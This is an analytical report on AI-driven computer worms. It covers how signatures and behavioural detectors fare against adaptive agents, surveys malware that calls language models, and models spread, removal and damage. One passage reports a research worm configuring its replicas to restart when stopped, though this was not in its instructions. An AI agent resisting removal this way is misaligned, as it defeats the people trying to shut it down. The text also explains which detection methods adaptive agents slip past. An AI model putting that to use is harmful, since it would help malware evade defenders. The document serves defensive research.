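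WannaCry's exploit was an obvious thing to look for. But Shai-Hulud spreads through valid publishing keys, and NotPetya often logged in with stolen passwords, so defenders didn't always have an exploit to look for. They could still identify both worms by their code, which was the same in every copy of a given version.

An AI agent that copies its harness unchanged could be recognisable in the same way. The table shows which signatures still match when only one thing changes between two infections.

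| What changes | Hash of the program's files | Byte pattern from the exploit | Vulnerability signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's files | Fails | Matches | Matches |
| The exploit, but not the flaw | Matches | May fail | Matches |
| The flaw | Matches | Fails | Fails |
| A valid password replaces the exploit | Matches | Fails | Fails |

The hash of the program's files, the crudest signature, stays the same when an agent takes a new route into a machine. But defenders can match it only once the files are on the machine or on their way there. By then the agent has usually broken in, though defenders may still prevent the copy from starting.

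An agent may also change its own files without trying to hide. The Toronto worm occasionally edited its code to get past an obstacle, and each edit gave that file a new hash. The other files would still have matched, so a defender would do better to collect hashes of many parts of the harness than to rely on one.

### Whether an agent really changes its route

The Toronto worm used many different routes. For most of its targets, the first way in was not a catalogued software flaw, so off-the-shelf vulnerability signatures would not have covered them. Logins with a weak or stolen password are even harder to cover, because they follow the protocol exactly and any signature that matched them would also match the legitimate user's logins.

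An agent that can change its route won't necessarily do so each time. Guan and colleagues list systematic password reuse across hosts among the worm's most recognisable behaviours. Companies often set up many machines from the same template, so a route that worked on one will probably work on the next, and a sensible agent would try it first. A signature from the first infection might then match many later ones. It would stop matching when the agent reached a different kind of machine, or when defenders blocked the route and the agent found another.

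Vulnerability signatures can also help against adaptive agents. An AI agent that attacks the flaw WannaCry used must still send the kind of message that triggers it, even if the rest of its code is new. Defenders can prepare signatures for known flaws before an outbreak. Guan and colleagues point out that most real attacks use disclosed flaws, unpatched systems, misconfigurations and common weaknesses rather than newly discovered flaws. Signatures can cover much of that list, but misconfigurations and passwords remain a serious gap.

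### The constants of an AI-driven worm

The Toronto worm left traces besides its reused passwords. Its back doors connected through unusual network ports, and it added its own login keys to the machines it took over. Guan and colleagues regard all of these as good targets for monitoring. In two runs, the worm also set its replicas to restart if somebody stopped them, although this was not in its instructions. A defender who had studied only the earlier runs would not have known to look for that behaviour.

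The researchers warn that these traces are specific to their prototype, which they gave no means of hiding, and are not inherent in AI-driven worms. This is convincing for the ports and login keys, which another developer could easily have chosen differently, but less so for the traces that come from using a language model at all.

The most obvious of these is the size of the weights. The two models that Raz, Udeshi and colleagues used in an AI-driven ransomware experiment took up about 14 and 65 gigabytes. Copying the smaller one over an office network at a gigabit per second would take about two minutes. Backups routinely transfer that much data, though it would be an enormous amount for a worm. The file is also easy to identify by its hash, since everyone who downloads the same version of an open-weight model gets the same file. But a match would show only that the machine has the model,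 which the owner may have installed. A match would be very suspicious on a hospital scanner, but it might be normal on a software company's server.

A machine that carries only the harness has no model weights for a defender to find, but it has to send queries to a model. Guan and colleagues report that their worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target. The traffic may still be light. In a test of the ransomware, it stayed below 30 kilobytes a second, so a defender would have to notice which program was making the connections and how regularly, rather than how much data it sent. The machine running the model has a heavier computing load, which a workstation's owner might notice. One more job would stand out much less on a shared cluster that is busy all day.

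Smaller models would weaken several of these traces at once. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) examines whether malware could carry its own model for the work that follows a break-in. At two bytes per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, and one with 100 million takes up 200 megabytes. Even if a model of the smaller size could do that work, a worm might still be unable to use it to break into the next machine, which is harder for a small model.

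If an outside company runs the worm's model, defenders can also look for the worm in the requests it sends there. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that several kinds of AI-powered malware have to submit stolen documents to an external model for analysis. The paper's canaries are markers hidden in documents, and they can reveal that someone has submitted a document to a model. The provider can also close the attacker's account. Neither measure would affect a worm that runs an open-weight model on captured hardware.

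### Malware that calls language models

Some malware already uses language models while it runs, and it shows how much a program can vary without becoming adaptive in the sense the argument requires.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program identified in June 2025. It queries Google's Gemini model for new versions of its own code, and one variant requested a complete rewrite every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, which makes it more like a worm than the other programs here. But its request to Gemini requires each version to keep the original decoy program, the Gemini API key and the code that requests the next rewrite. Its developer had disabled the self-updating function in samples Google examined. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a network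 or device, and took action against the associated accounts and other assets.

If PROMPTFLUX worked as intended, old file hashes would quickly become useless, but it would still spread in the same few ways. It is essentially a polymorphic program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used a related program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It calls this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL prompts an open-weight model on Hugging Face to write commands for collecting system information and documents. The wording of the commands can vary, but the prompts are written into the program. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands without checking them, so it cannot revise a plan after a failure.

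The best-known case, PromptLock, turned out to be a university prototype rather than an attack. ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, announced the discovery in August 2025 and called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files, but had not seen any used against a victim. Researchers at New York University then contacted the company about a prototype of theirs that closely resembled PromptLock. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that the two were the same.

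*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains written requests instead of finished attack code. It sends the requests to a model, runs the scripts that come back, and has the model check the results and correct mistakes. The researchers tested it on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, with ten different sets of files for each. No two scripts were identical, even when the request was the same. Some of the variation came from errors, such as the smaller model's encryption code, which followed the intended standard in only one of the eight runs in which it encrypted the files.

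The overall plan varied much less than the scripts. The program always surveyed the machine, picked out valuable files, acted on them and wrote a ransom note. The models chose among three prepared kinds of attack and almost always made the same choice for the same kind of machine. Because the scripts varied, a hash of one would be useless against the next, but a hash of the program itself would match every copy. ESET published hashes for seven samples. The program did not spread to other computers, and the researchers assumed it was already running on the victim's machine.

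The prototype is clearer evidence that behavioural detection may miss adaptive malware. Defenders look for the rapid reading and rewriting of large amounts of data that is typical of ransomware. In a detailed test on the server, the AI-driven version encrypted only the nine files it had identified as sensitive, and caused none of the usual surge in disk activity. Raz and colleagues attribute this to its choice of targets. A program that can identify which files matter needs to encrypt far fewer of them, so a detector set to notice large volumes may miss it.

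The prompts that a program sends to a language model can serve as signatures. *LABScon25 Replay*, a recorded talk by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne, describes how they searched a year of VirusTotal submissions for prompts and for the keys that programs use to access commercial models. They found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. Many harmless programs contain such keys, so they used small language models to judge whether the accompanying prompts looked malicious. This led them to previously unknown malware, including MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware that uses a language model. The same search might find an AI worm's harness, although a worm with its own model would not need a key.

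A more recent program, CLOSEDQUORUM, lets AI models decide what it does. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, described it in September 2026. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that the program queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before selecting its next action. It counts their answers and follows the winning choice, with no person issuing the commands (Neely, 2026, *When command and control moves into model APIs*). Its sequence of actions can therefore vary as well as its code. But somebody still has to install the program and supply working accounts, and the providers can refuse requests or close those accounts. The public sample contains dummy credentials, and Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used it in an attack. Talos has also released CAIRN, an open-source framework for finding malware that uses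 AI (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*).

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (Unit 42, 2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on the machines of Unit 42's customers. Products from Unit 42's parent company blocked all 12 using the same methods that catch conventional malware. The most widespread was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations. Its valid digital signature (a certificate of who published it) at first made it look legitimate, but its unusual publisher and contents revealed that it was malicious.

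Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware runs. This seems right for those 12 samples, which included seven versions of a ransomware program that people had probably written with AI help, and several conventional programs with AI branding or AI-assisted delivery. None is described as planning its attack as it runs, so the result is good news about the AI-related malware of early 2025 but weak evidence about adaptive worms. The data from customers' machines also end in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX, and a survey that starts from known samples can't count malware that nobody has noticed.

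### The false-alarm problem

If signatures become less reliable, it is natural for defenders to rely more on behavioural detection. But malicious events are so rare compared with ordinary ones that even an accurate detector's alarms are mostly false.

Suppose a company's network generates a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them are malicious. A behavioural detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

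Catching the tenth malicious event would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. To make half of them real, the company would have to cut false alarms from one in a thousand harmless events to about nine in a million. A good signature can achieve that rate because harmless files and messages almost never match it. If defenders lost signatures, they would therefore miss more attacks and also lose many of the alerts they can act on without a long investigation.

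Defenders can recover some of this precision by combining evidence. If the company raises an alert only when two independent detectors, each as accurate as the one above, flag the same event, it will catch about 8 of the 10 malicious events (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) and raise only about one false alarm a day (0.1% × 0.1% is one in a million). The improvement would be smaller in practice because real detectors are never fully independent. For example, an administrator doing unusual work at night might trigger both. But a login at an odd hour, followed by a large transfer to a machine that has never received one, is much stronger evidence than either event alone.

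A spreading worm also gives defenders more than one chance to detect it. Suppose the company has a single detector and enough staff to check 100 of the 1,009 alerts each day, chosen at random. They will check at least one of the 9 real alerts on about 61% of days, and the chance of doing so within three days is about 94%. If all the malicious events come from one worm, finding one may be enough to start a search for the rest. This assumes that the staff recognise a real alert when they examine it, which is doubtful when the event is a login with the correct password. Finding one also helps only if the worm is slow enough for a search to matter, as the Toronto worm was.

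### Which kinds of detection weaken

Byte patterns taken from a particular exploit lose the most effectiveness, because an agent can write a new attack for each host. Vulnerability signatures still work as well against the flaws they describe, but those flaws make up a smaller share of the ways the agent can spread. File hashes and searches for prompts should still find an unmodified harness, but they will go out of date sooner if replicas edit themselves or the worm's author releases new versions.

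Behavioural detection is more reliable when it looks for something the attacker can't easily do without. A worm that spreads over a network has to contact other machines, gain the ability to run programs on them, and start its copies. If it uses a language model, it also has to run the model itself or connect to one elsewhere. Raz and colleagues recommend monitoring access to sensitive files, planting decoys, and controlling which outside model services a machine can contact. The first two would also work against a worm that carries its own model, and decoys cause few false alarms. Rules based on one program's habits, such as the ports it uses or how many files it changes, are much less dependable.

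So defenders can no longer safely assume that someone will catch an early replica and that its signature will match the later ones. No experiment has tested whether adaptive worms would go unnoticed, since the Toronto network had no active defences. Guan and colleagues plan to release that test network publicly so that other researchers can use it to test defences against adaptive worms.

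## How far a worm can spread, and what sets the limit

Even a worm that nobody detects eventually runs out of machines it can enter. Researchers estimate how many machines a worm will infect, and how quickly, using a model from epidemiology. The model fitted the fast worms of the early 2000s well, and it also helps distinguish what changes when a worm can adapt from what stays the same.

### The logistic model

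Suppose a worm is able to enter N hosts, its susceptible population, and has infected I of them by time t. At the start, when almost all of the N hosts are uninfected, each copy infects β new hosts per hour, so I copies infect βI. Later, some of the hosts that the copies attack already have the worm. If the copies pick their targets at random, a fraction I/N of their attacks hit such hosts, and only the remaining 1 − I/N produce new infections. The number of new infections per hour, written dI/dt, is therefore:

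dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Staniford and colleagues derived this equation for Code Red, using K for β and working with the infected proportion I/N. It is known as the logistic equation, and its solution is:

I(t) = N / (1 + e^(−β(t − T)))

Here T is the time at which the worm has infected half of the hosts it can enter.

While I is much smaller than N, the number of infections grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/β hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). As I approaches N, growth slows, and the total levels off at N whatever the value of β.

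Staniford and colleagues assumed in their model that every copy spreads equally fast and that an infected host stays infected. They also left out patching during the outbreak, computers switched off at night, and spread behind firewalls.

### Code Red and Slammer

The first version of Code Red, which appeared on 13 July 2001, barely spread. Its author had given every copy's random number generator the same starting value, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order. Extra copies added almost nothing to the spread, and the number of infections grew by a roughly constant amount per hour instead of doubling. A corrected version began to spread on 19 July, and Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours.

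Staniford and colleagues fitted the model to hourly counts of probes reaching one organisation, and found that each copy initially infected about 1.8 hosts per hour. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC, but its growth levelled off a few hours earlier because it had already reached most of the servers it could enter.

Calculating from the worm's probing rate gives almost exactly the same figure. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the two outbreaks, each copy of Code Red probed about six addresses a second. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 359,000 vulnerable hosts, roughly one probe in 12,000 would reach a vulnerable host. At six probes a second, each copy would find 1.8 of them an hour.

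At that rate, Code Red infections would double every 23 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts the doubling time at 37 minutes, and the slides put it at about 40. Code Red's speed is therefore known only to within a factor of about two, but that is precise enough to compare it with Slammer.

Slammer began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 hosts, and probably more, because faults in its random number generator kept many copies from ever probing the addresses the researchers were monitoring.

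Both worms chose addresses at random, but Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address before it could attack. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that was both the probe and the attack, so a copy could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. Moore and colleagues estimate that each copy sent an average of about 4,000 packets a second early in the outbreak. After about three minutes, the copies together were sending more than 55 million packets a second and had begun to use up the available bandwidth. Each new copy then took capacity from the others, so the model's assumption of a constant β no longer held.

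Slammer was roughly a hundred times faster than Code Red, but by the available counts it infected only about a fifth as many machines.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Each of these worms had one exploit, which determined N, the number of hosts it could infect. Faster probing could not increase that number. Microsoft had released a patch for Slammer's flaw the previous summer, so the worm could infect only unpatched machines.

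Patching also slows a worm that searches at random, because its probes find vulnerable hosts less often. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001 with the same code, each copy infected about 0.7 hosts an hour, down from 1.8 in the first outbreak. Staniford and colleagues infer that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to less than 40% of its earlier level. The maximum number of infected hosts would therefore have fallen from about 359,000 to about 140,000, and the doubling time, on their figures, would have risen from 23 minutes to about an hour.

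The worm's predictability helped defenders. They knew which flaw it exploited, and patching each server reduced both how far and how fast it could spread.

### Ten weaknesses instead of one

In a hypothetical network of 1,000 hosts, there are ten kinds of weakness, and each host has each one with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A worm that can exploit only one kind can infect about 200 hosts, and once everyone has patched that weakness, it can infect none.

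A worm that can exploit all ten flaws fails only on hosts that have none of them. A host has none with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so the worm can reach about 893 hosts. If everybody patches one of the ten flaws, it can still reach 1 − 0.8⁹ of the network, or about 866 hosts. That patch protects only about 27 more hosts from this worm, although it completely stopped the first one.

Real attacks often fail. Guan and colleagues report that the Toronto worm's exploitation step succeeded 44% of the time. If each route works at that rate and the worm tries each one once, the chance that a given weakness lets it in falls from 0.2 to 0.088. The worm can then enter about 602 hosts, or 564 after one flaw is patched.

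| Kinds of weakness left unpatched | Hosts reachable if every route works | Hosts reachable if each route works 44% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 893 | 602 |
| 9 | 866 | 564 |
| 5 | 672 | 369 |
| 3 | 488 | 241 |
| 2 | 360 | 168 |
| 1 | 200 | 88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every route works, defenders would have to patch eight of the ten flaws on every host to cut the worm's reach by more than half. The first few patches achieve little because most of the hosts they protect have another weakness. Three independent attempts at each route would increase the worm's reach from 602 hosts to about 835.

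An ordinary worm carrying ten ready-made exploits would have the same N as an agent that worked out the same ten attacks. But an analyst could calculate the 893 beforehand only for the worm, because nobody can list the agent's routes in advance.

However, an incomplete list matters less for a worm that already has many routes. An eleventh kind of weakness, as common as the others, would raise N only from 893 to 914. On this network, assuming that such a worm could enter every host would overstate its reach only slightly, whereas assuming this for a worm with one route would overstate its reach fivefold.

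### Weaknesses that occur together

The example overstates how far the worm can spread because it treats weaknesses as independent. In practice, an administrator who forgets one patch has probably forgotten others, so some hosts have many weaknesses and others have none. Extra weaknesses on a host the worm can already enter do little to help it spread.

Suppose half of the 1,000 hosts are neglected and the other half are well maintained, so that each weakness is present with probability 0.35 on a neglected host and 0.05 on a well-maintained one. The average is still 0.2, but the worm can now reach about 694 hosts instead of 893. In the extreme case, 200 hosts have all ten weaknesses and the rest have none, so a worm that can exploit all ten reaches no more hosts than a worm that can exploit only one. But patching a single flaw would protect none of those 200 hosts. Clustering therefore reduces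 the number of hosts the worm can reach without making it any easier to reduce that number further by patching one flaw at a time.

Some evidence from 2001 suggests that a host with one weakness is more likely to have others. Staniford and colleagues counted the hosts that attacked one American laboratory over several months: 139,000 infected with Code Red, 125,000 with a separate worm called Code Red II, and 63,000 with a third, Nimda. About 20,000 of these hosts had two of the worms and 1,000 had all three. If each worm had infected hosts independently among ten million web servers, about 3,400 hosts would have had two and about 11 all three. But Code Red and Code Red II used the same flaw, and Nimda could enter through a back door that Code Red II had left. These links explain some, perhaps most, of the overlap.

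The trade-press article *Code Red* (2001) describes similar evidence from a survey by the internet monitoring company Netcraft. Code Red's publicity led many companies to patch their web servers for the first time. Between June and August, the share of servers with a different weakness, administration pages open to any internet user, fell from 35% to 10%. So a scare about one flaw may lead administrators to fix several, and the worm in the example would then lose more than 27 hosts.

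The opposite arrangement, in which every host had exactly two of the ten weaknesses, would help the worm. The average would again be 0.2, but a worm with all ten routes could reach all 1,000 hosts. The Toronto test network was close to this arrangement because the researchers gave every host at least one weakness.

### A ceiling that moves

In the standard model, N stays constant or falls as people install patches. For an adaptive worm it can also rise during the outbreak.

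New disclosures are one cause. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm like theirs could use a newly published flaw within hours, before most owners have a patch. They note that human attackers exploited one of the flaws in their test within ten hours of its disclosure. If defenders patch one of the example's ten flaws on every machine, but an equally common flaw becomes public that week, the worm's reach returns to 893.

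The worm can also raise N as it spreads, because each host it enters may hold passwords to others. Older worms also depended to some extent on earlier infections. Nimda, for example, could enter through back doors that Code Red II had left the month before, so a scan for vulnerable software could not have given the right number of susceptible hosts.

### What adaptation costs in speed

An adaptive worm has a wider reach than an ordinary worm but takes longer to attack each target. An ordinary worm can send its exploit in a fraction of a second, whereas the Toronto worm needed hundreds of queries to its model for each target.

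| Worm | Hosts reached | Early growth | What limited the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Bandwidth |
| Code Red (2001) | About 359,000 | Doubled every 37 minutes | Waiting for replies |
| Toronto worm (2026) | About 20 of 33 in a week | Linear; half the network in about five days | Queries to the model |
| Small-model worm on household devices | None, an estimate only | Doubling every few days | Slow hardware |

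Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic estimate a "doubling time of days" for household devices. To grow from one copy to 75,000, a worm has to double about 16 times. This would take a little over two minutes at Slammer's early rate and about seven weeks at one doubling every three days.

Guan and colleagues report that the number of hosts infected by the Toronto worm grew linearly at first, then slowed as only the difficult hosts remained. The linear growth is more surprising than the worm's slowness, because if each replica works as fast as its parent, twice as many replicas should produce twice as many new infections. Guan and colleagues don't explain the linear phase, but the shared processors may be responsible. Each run could make only about ten queries at once, however many replicas it had, so beyond a certain point a new replica mainly lengthened the queue. If so, a shared resource limited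 the replicas, as it did Slammer's copies when they filled the internet's connections. A network of 33 hosts also leaves little room for doubling, so the experiment doesn't show how the worm would grow on a large network where it captured new processors as it spread.

At a steady rate of about three new hosts a day, roughly the Toronto rate, a worm would take almost a year to infect 1,000 hosts. If the number of infected hosts doubled every three days, it would take a month.

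AI-driven worms do not necessarily spread at a pace of days. Palisade's chain across four countries averaged 54 minutes per hop on data-centre processors, although its targets were easy and most attempts in the related tests failed. Guan and colleagues expect the time they measured to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient. An agent could also save time on a network of identical machines by reusing the method that worked on the first one.

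### How removal changes the outcome

Slammer spread too fast for removal to matter. Many sites started blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved their networks, but by then the worm had infected almost every host it could. Moore and colleagues conclude that adding filters by hand does nothing to limit the number of infections in such a fast outbreak. People do have time to act against a worm that takes days to copy itself.

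Suppose each replica makes one new copy every two days while there are still plenty of targets. If defenders remove replicas after one day on average, each one makes an average of half a copy in its lifetime. A hundred replicas leave 50 successors, which leave 25, and the outbreak dies out after about 200 infections, including the first hundred. If defenders take four days on average to remove replicas of the same worm, each one makes two copies, and a hundred replicas become 200 and then 400.

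With a removal rate γ, the share of replicas that defenders remove per day, the equation becomes:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Early in an outbreak, each replica makes an average of R = β/γ copies before somebody removes it, where β is the number of copies it makes per day and γ is the daily removal rate. The worm spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. If replicas make 0.5 copies per day and last four days on average, γ is 0.25 and R is 2. Even then, an outbreak from a single replica may fail by chance, for example if that replica is removed before it makes a copy. The probability of early failure is between about 20% and 50%, depending on how much the time to removal varies.

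R falls below 1 when defenders remove the average replica before it can make one copy. They would have had about 12 seconds for Slammer and, at the rate Staniford and colleagues found, about half an hour for Code Red. For a worm that doubles every three days, they would have a little over four days. Judging by the Toronto figures, they would probably have had a similar amount of time there. If the number of replicas rose steadily from one to about 21 over the week, each made a copy roughly every four days on average. Defenders would have had less time at the start, when more easy targets were left.

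Four days is a realistic target for a company that knows it has been attacked, but much less so for the owner of an infected television box. The four days also start at infection, not discovery, so a worm that stays hidden for a week can spread for that week before anyone responds.

Cleaning a host may not protect it from an adaptive worm. After an ordinary worm, the owner removes the program and installs the patch, and that worm can't infect the host again. An adaptive worm may come back another way, and Guan and colleagues expect surviving replicas to be able to retake cleaned machines. In the example, about 624 of the 893 reachable hosts have at least two weaknesses. If each owner closed only the weakness the worm had used, 70% of the cleaned hosts would still be open to it.

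How the outbreak ends depends largely on whether cleaned hosts become immune. If they do, a worm with an R of 2 eventually infects about 80% of the susceptible population and then dies out. If they can be reinfected, the number of infected hosts settles at N(1 − γ/β), which is about half of the susceptible population when R is 2, and the outbreak continues until defenders clean hosts faster or close more of the worm's routes.

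### Scarce processors and the claim of zero marginal cost

Guan and colleagues see a serious economic imbalance in the worm's use of stolen processors, because each new infection costs the attacker nothing while defenders have to pay for every machine they protect or repair. The researchers point out that ordinary worms also spread at almost no cost per infection. An attack tailored to one machine used to take an expert's time, but it could now become just as cheap.

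This seems right about the attacker's expenses. But each infection still takes up time on a suitable processor that the worm can't use to attack something else, so a shortage of processors can drastically slow the spread even though money will not stop it.

In the Toronto experiment, the newer processors could each answer about six queries at once and the older ones about three. If each working replica needs one query at a time, a newer processor can support about six working replicas. The five hosts meant to have newer processors could have supported about 30, enough for nearly the whole network. If only one host in a hundred had a newer processor, six replicas in every hundred could work at any moment. A worm that would otherwise double every three days would then double about every 50 days.

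An agent could reduce this problem by looking first for machines that have these processors. But their owners have good reason to guard them, because a single processor costs $25,000 to $40,000 and is usually in demand.

Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia, the leading maker of these processors, shipped 15 to 20 million for data centres over four years, most of them large enough for the worm's model. This looks more like a generous estimate than the lower bound they call it. They divided about $472 billion of revenue by the price of a processor, but at $40,000 each, that revenue would pay for about 12 million, and some of it came from networking equipment. Data centres also put several processors in one server, so there are fewer hosts to capture than processors. The total is still large, but a worm can use only the processors it can reach from where it starts, and most office networks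 probably have few or none.

Cheap devices avoid the shortage but run models much more slowly. In a test, Anthropic ran one model across 15 television boxes. *Anthropic惊人预警* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, applies that result to Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. At 15 boxes per model, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies. But Anthropic's boxes shared a local network, whereas hijacked boxes are mostly in different homes and would have to send every intermediate result over the internet. All 15 boxes must also be working at once. If each is switched on and connected 95% of the time, all 15 will be available only about 46% of the time, unless the worm can replace missing boxes. The 133,000 figure is therefore an upper limit on the number of very slow models, and we can infer little from it about how fast they could infect other devices.

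### Network boundaries

In the basic model, every copy can reach every susceptible host, as in the Toronto network. Guan and colleagues recommend segmenting networks and requiring each user and machine to prove its identity for every connection.

Suppose the 1,000 hosts in the example are split into ten segments of 100. A worm that can use all ten routes but can't leave its segment reaches only about 89 hosts. If it can sometimes cross between segments, the same threshold applies to segments as to hosts. If each infected segment infects an average of 0.5 others, the outbreak reaches about two segments, or 180 hosts, however good the worm is at breaking into individual machines.

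Barriers work less well against a worm that can spread by several routes. Nimda had at least five, including email attachments, infected web pages and shared folders, and it spread widely behind company firewalls. Many firewalls let email through and relied on the mail server to remove anything dangerous, but mail servers had no signature for Nimda in the first minutes or hours. Code Red II used a simpler method, directing seven-eighths of its probes at addresses close to its own, so one copy that got inside a network could quickly find the other vulnerable hosts there.

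How far a worm spreads also depends on what traffic defenders have to block. Slammer used a network port that few organisations needed for communication across the internet, so blocking it did little harm. Moore and colleagues warn that if a worm used a common service such as the web, blocking it could do more damage than the worm. An agent that logs in with stolen passwords uses the same connections that employees need. Segmentation still helps against such an agent, but only if each password gives access to only a few machines.

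### What kind of bound is left

Even an adaptive worm can't infect more hosts than it can reach. The total number of hosts may be a good enough upper limit for a small isolated network, but for the internet it is too high to be much use in planning a response.

In practice, the model's skill further limits how far the worm can spread. The Toronto worm failed to take over about ten hosts in an average run, although all of them had weaknesses. An assessor could measure this limit by testing a model against many kinds of machine. Unlike a count of unpatched computers, the result would depend on the harness and on how long the worm could keep trying. It would also become outdated when somebody released a better model of the same size.

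A limit on speed may be more useful. If the number of replicas can't double faster than once every two days, one replica can become at most 128 in two weeks. This bound holds whichever weaknesses the worm finds, but it is very sensitive to the assumed speed. If the doubling time is really one day, the figure is 16,384. The bound also limits the spread only up to a certain date, so it helps only defenders who expect to respond by then.

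If defenders keep R below 1, an outbreak that starts with one replica reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) hosts, including the first. That is two hosts when R is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. A small error in estimating R therefore changes the expected total greatly when R is close to 1, and above 1 this limit no longer applies. R also varies between networks, so a worm that quickly dies out in a well-run bank may keep spreading among home devices that nobody checks.

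There is still a bound on spread, but it is weaker. To estimate it, an assessor has to combine the number of reachable hosts, the model's measured skill, the supply of processors, the barriers between networks and the time defenders take to remove the worm, rather than count the machines with one flaw. Several of these depend on the defenders and can't be learned by studying the worm. A sound estimate would give a range for a particular network over a stated period, and would need revising whenever a more capable small model became available.

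## Damage estimates based on past worms

Policymakers usually want to know how much financial harm a worm could do, as well as how many machines it could reach. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks AI abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in harm. Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate the financial harm from AI-assisted worms, using the record of past outbreaks and a survey. They considered only worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017.

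### Elite exploits and the risk model

The estimate centres on "elite" exploits, which need no action from the victim, let the attacker run any code remotely, give administrator rights or higher, and work on more than ten million systems. EternalBlue, which WannaCry used, met all four conditions. The exploits in Code Red and Slammer did not, because too few machines ran the software they attacked.

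The risk model sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. For each class, it multiplies the chance that an attacker could build such a worm within a year by the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release it. If the results are p₁ to p₅, the chance of at least one attack in a year is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage per attack gives the expected damage. The model covers only the first major attack, because that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

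The table shows the median estimates that Halstead and Righetti give for a world without further AI progress. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one would release it | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
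| Team of ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together, these estimates give about a 4% chance of an attack each year. At $10 billion per attack, the expected damage would be about $420 million a year. Nearly all the risk comes from states, because the people most willing to release a worm can't build one.

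Suppose AI raised the professionals' chance of developing an elite exploit to 25% and changed nothing else. The total would rise only to about 6%, because they would still have an 8% chance of building the rest of the worm. If AI solved that problem for them too, the total would be about 25%. The result depends heavily on whether a model that can write the exploit can also help build the rest of the worm. Halstead and Righetti think it probably could, since both tasks draw on general coding ability.

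The model also handles large groups awkwardly, because it assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable, and the class of professionals may have 10,000 to 100,000 members. If ten of them were willing to attack and each independently had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 18% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the model should perhaps have included the number of attackers separately.

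### The costs of WannaCry and NotPetya

Published damage figures for older worms are mostly unreliable. One dataset lists the cost of SoBig, a 2003 email worm, as $65 billion, but estimates given at a congressional hearing that year ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti therefore rely on the two worms from 2017.

For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti give most weight to a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies. Crosignani and colleagues also compared those companies' customers with similar firms and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion. The $9.1 billion total may be too high because some of the lost sales went to competitors, or too low because it leaves out Ukrainian companies, and Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. A cruder calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's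 claim about the national economy gives $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion.

The evidence for WannaCry is weaker, and the figure the paper uses most often, about $1 billion, is one defensible guess among several. It is scaled up from an estimated £6 million cost to English hospitals. Assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection gives an upper figure of $4 billion. But a government estimate put the cost to the health service at £92 million. If the rest of the world economy suffered in proportion, the £6 million estimate would imply $4.4 billion in damage worldwide, and the £92 million estimate would imply $68 billion.

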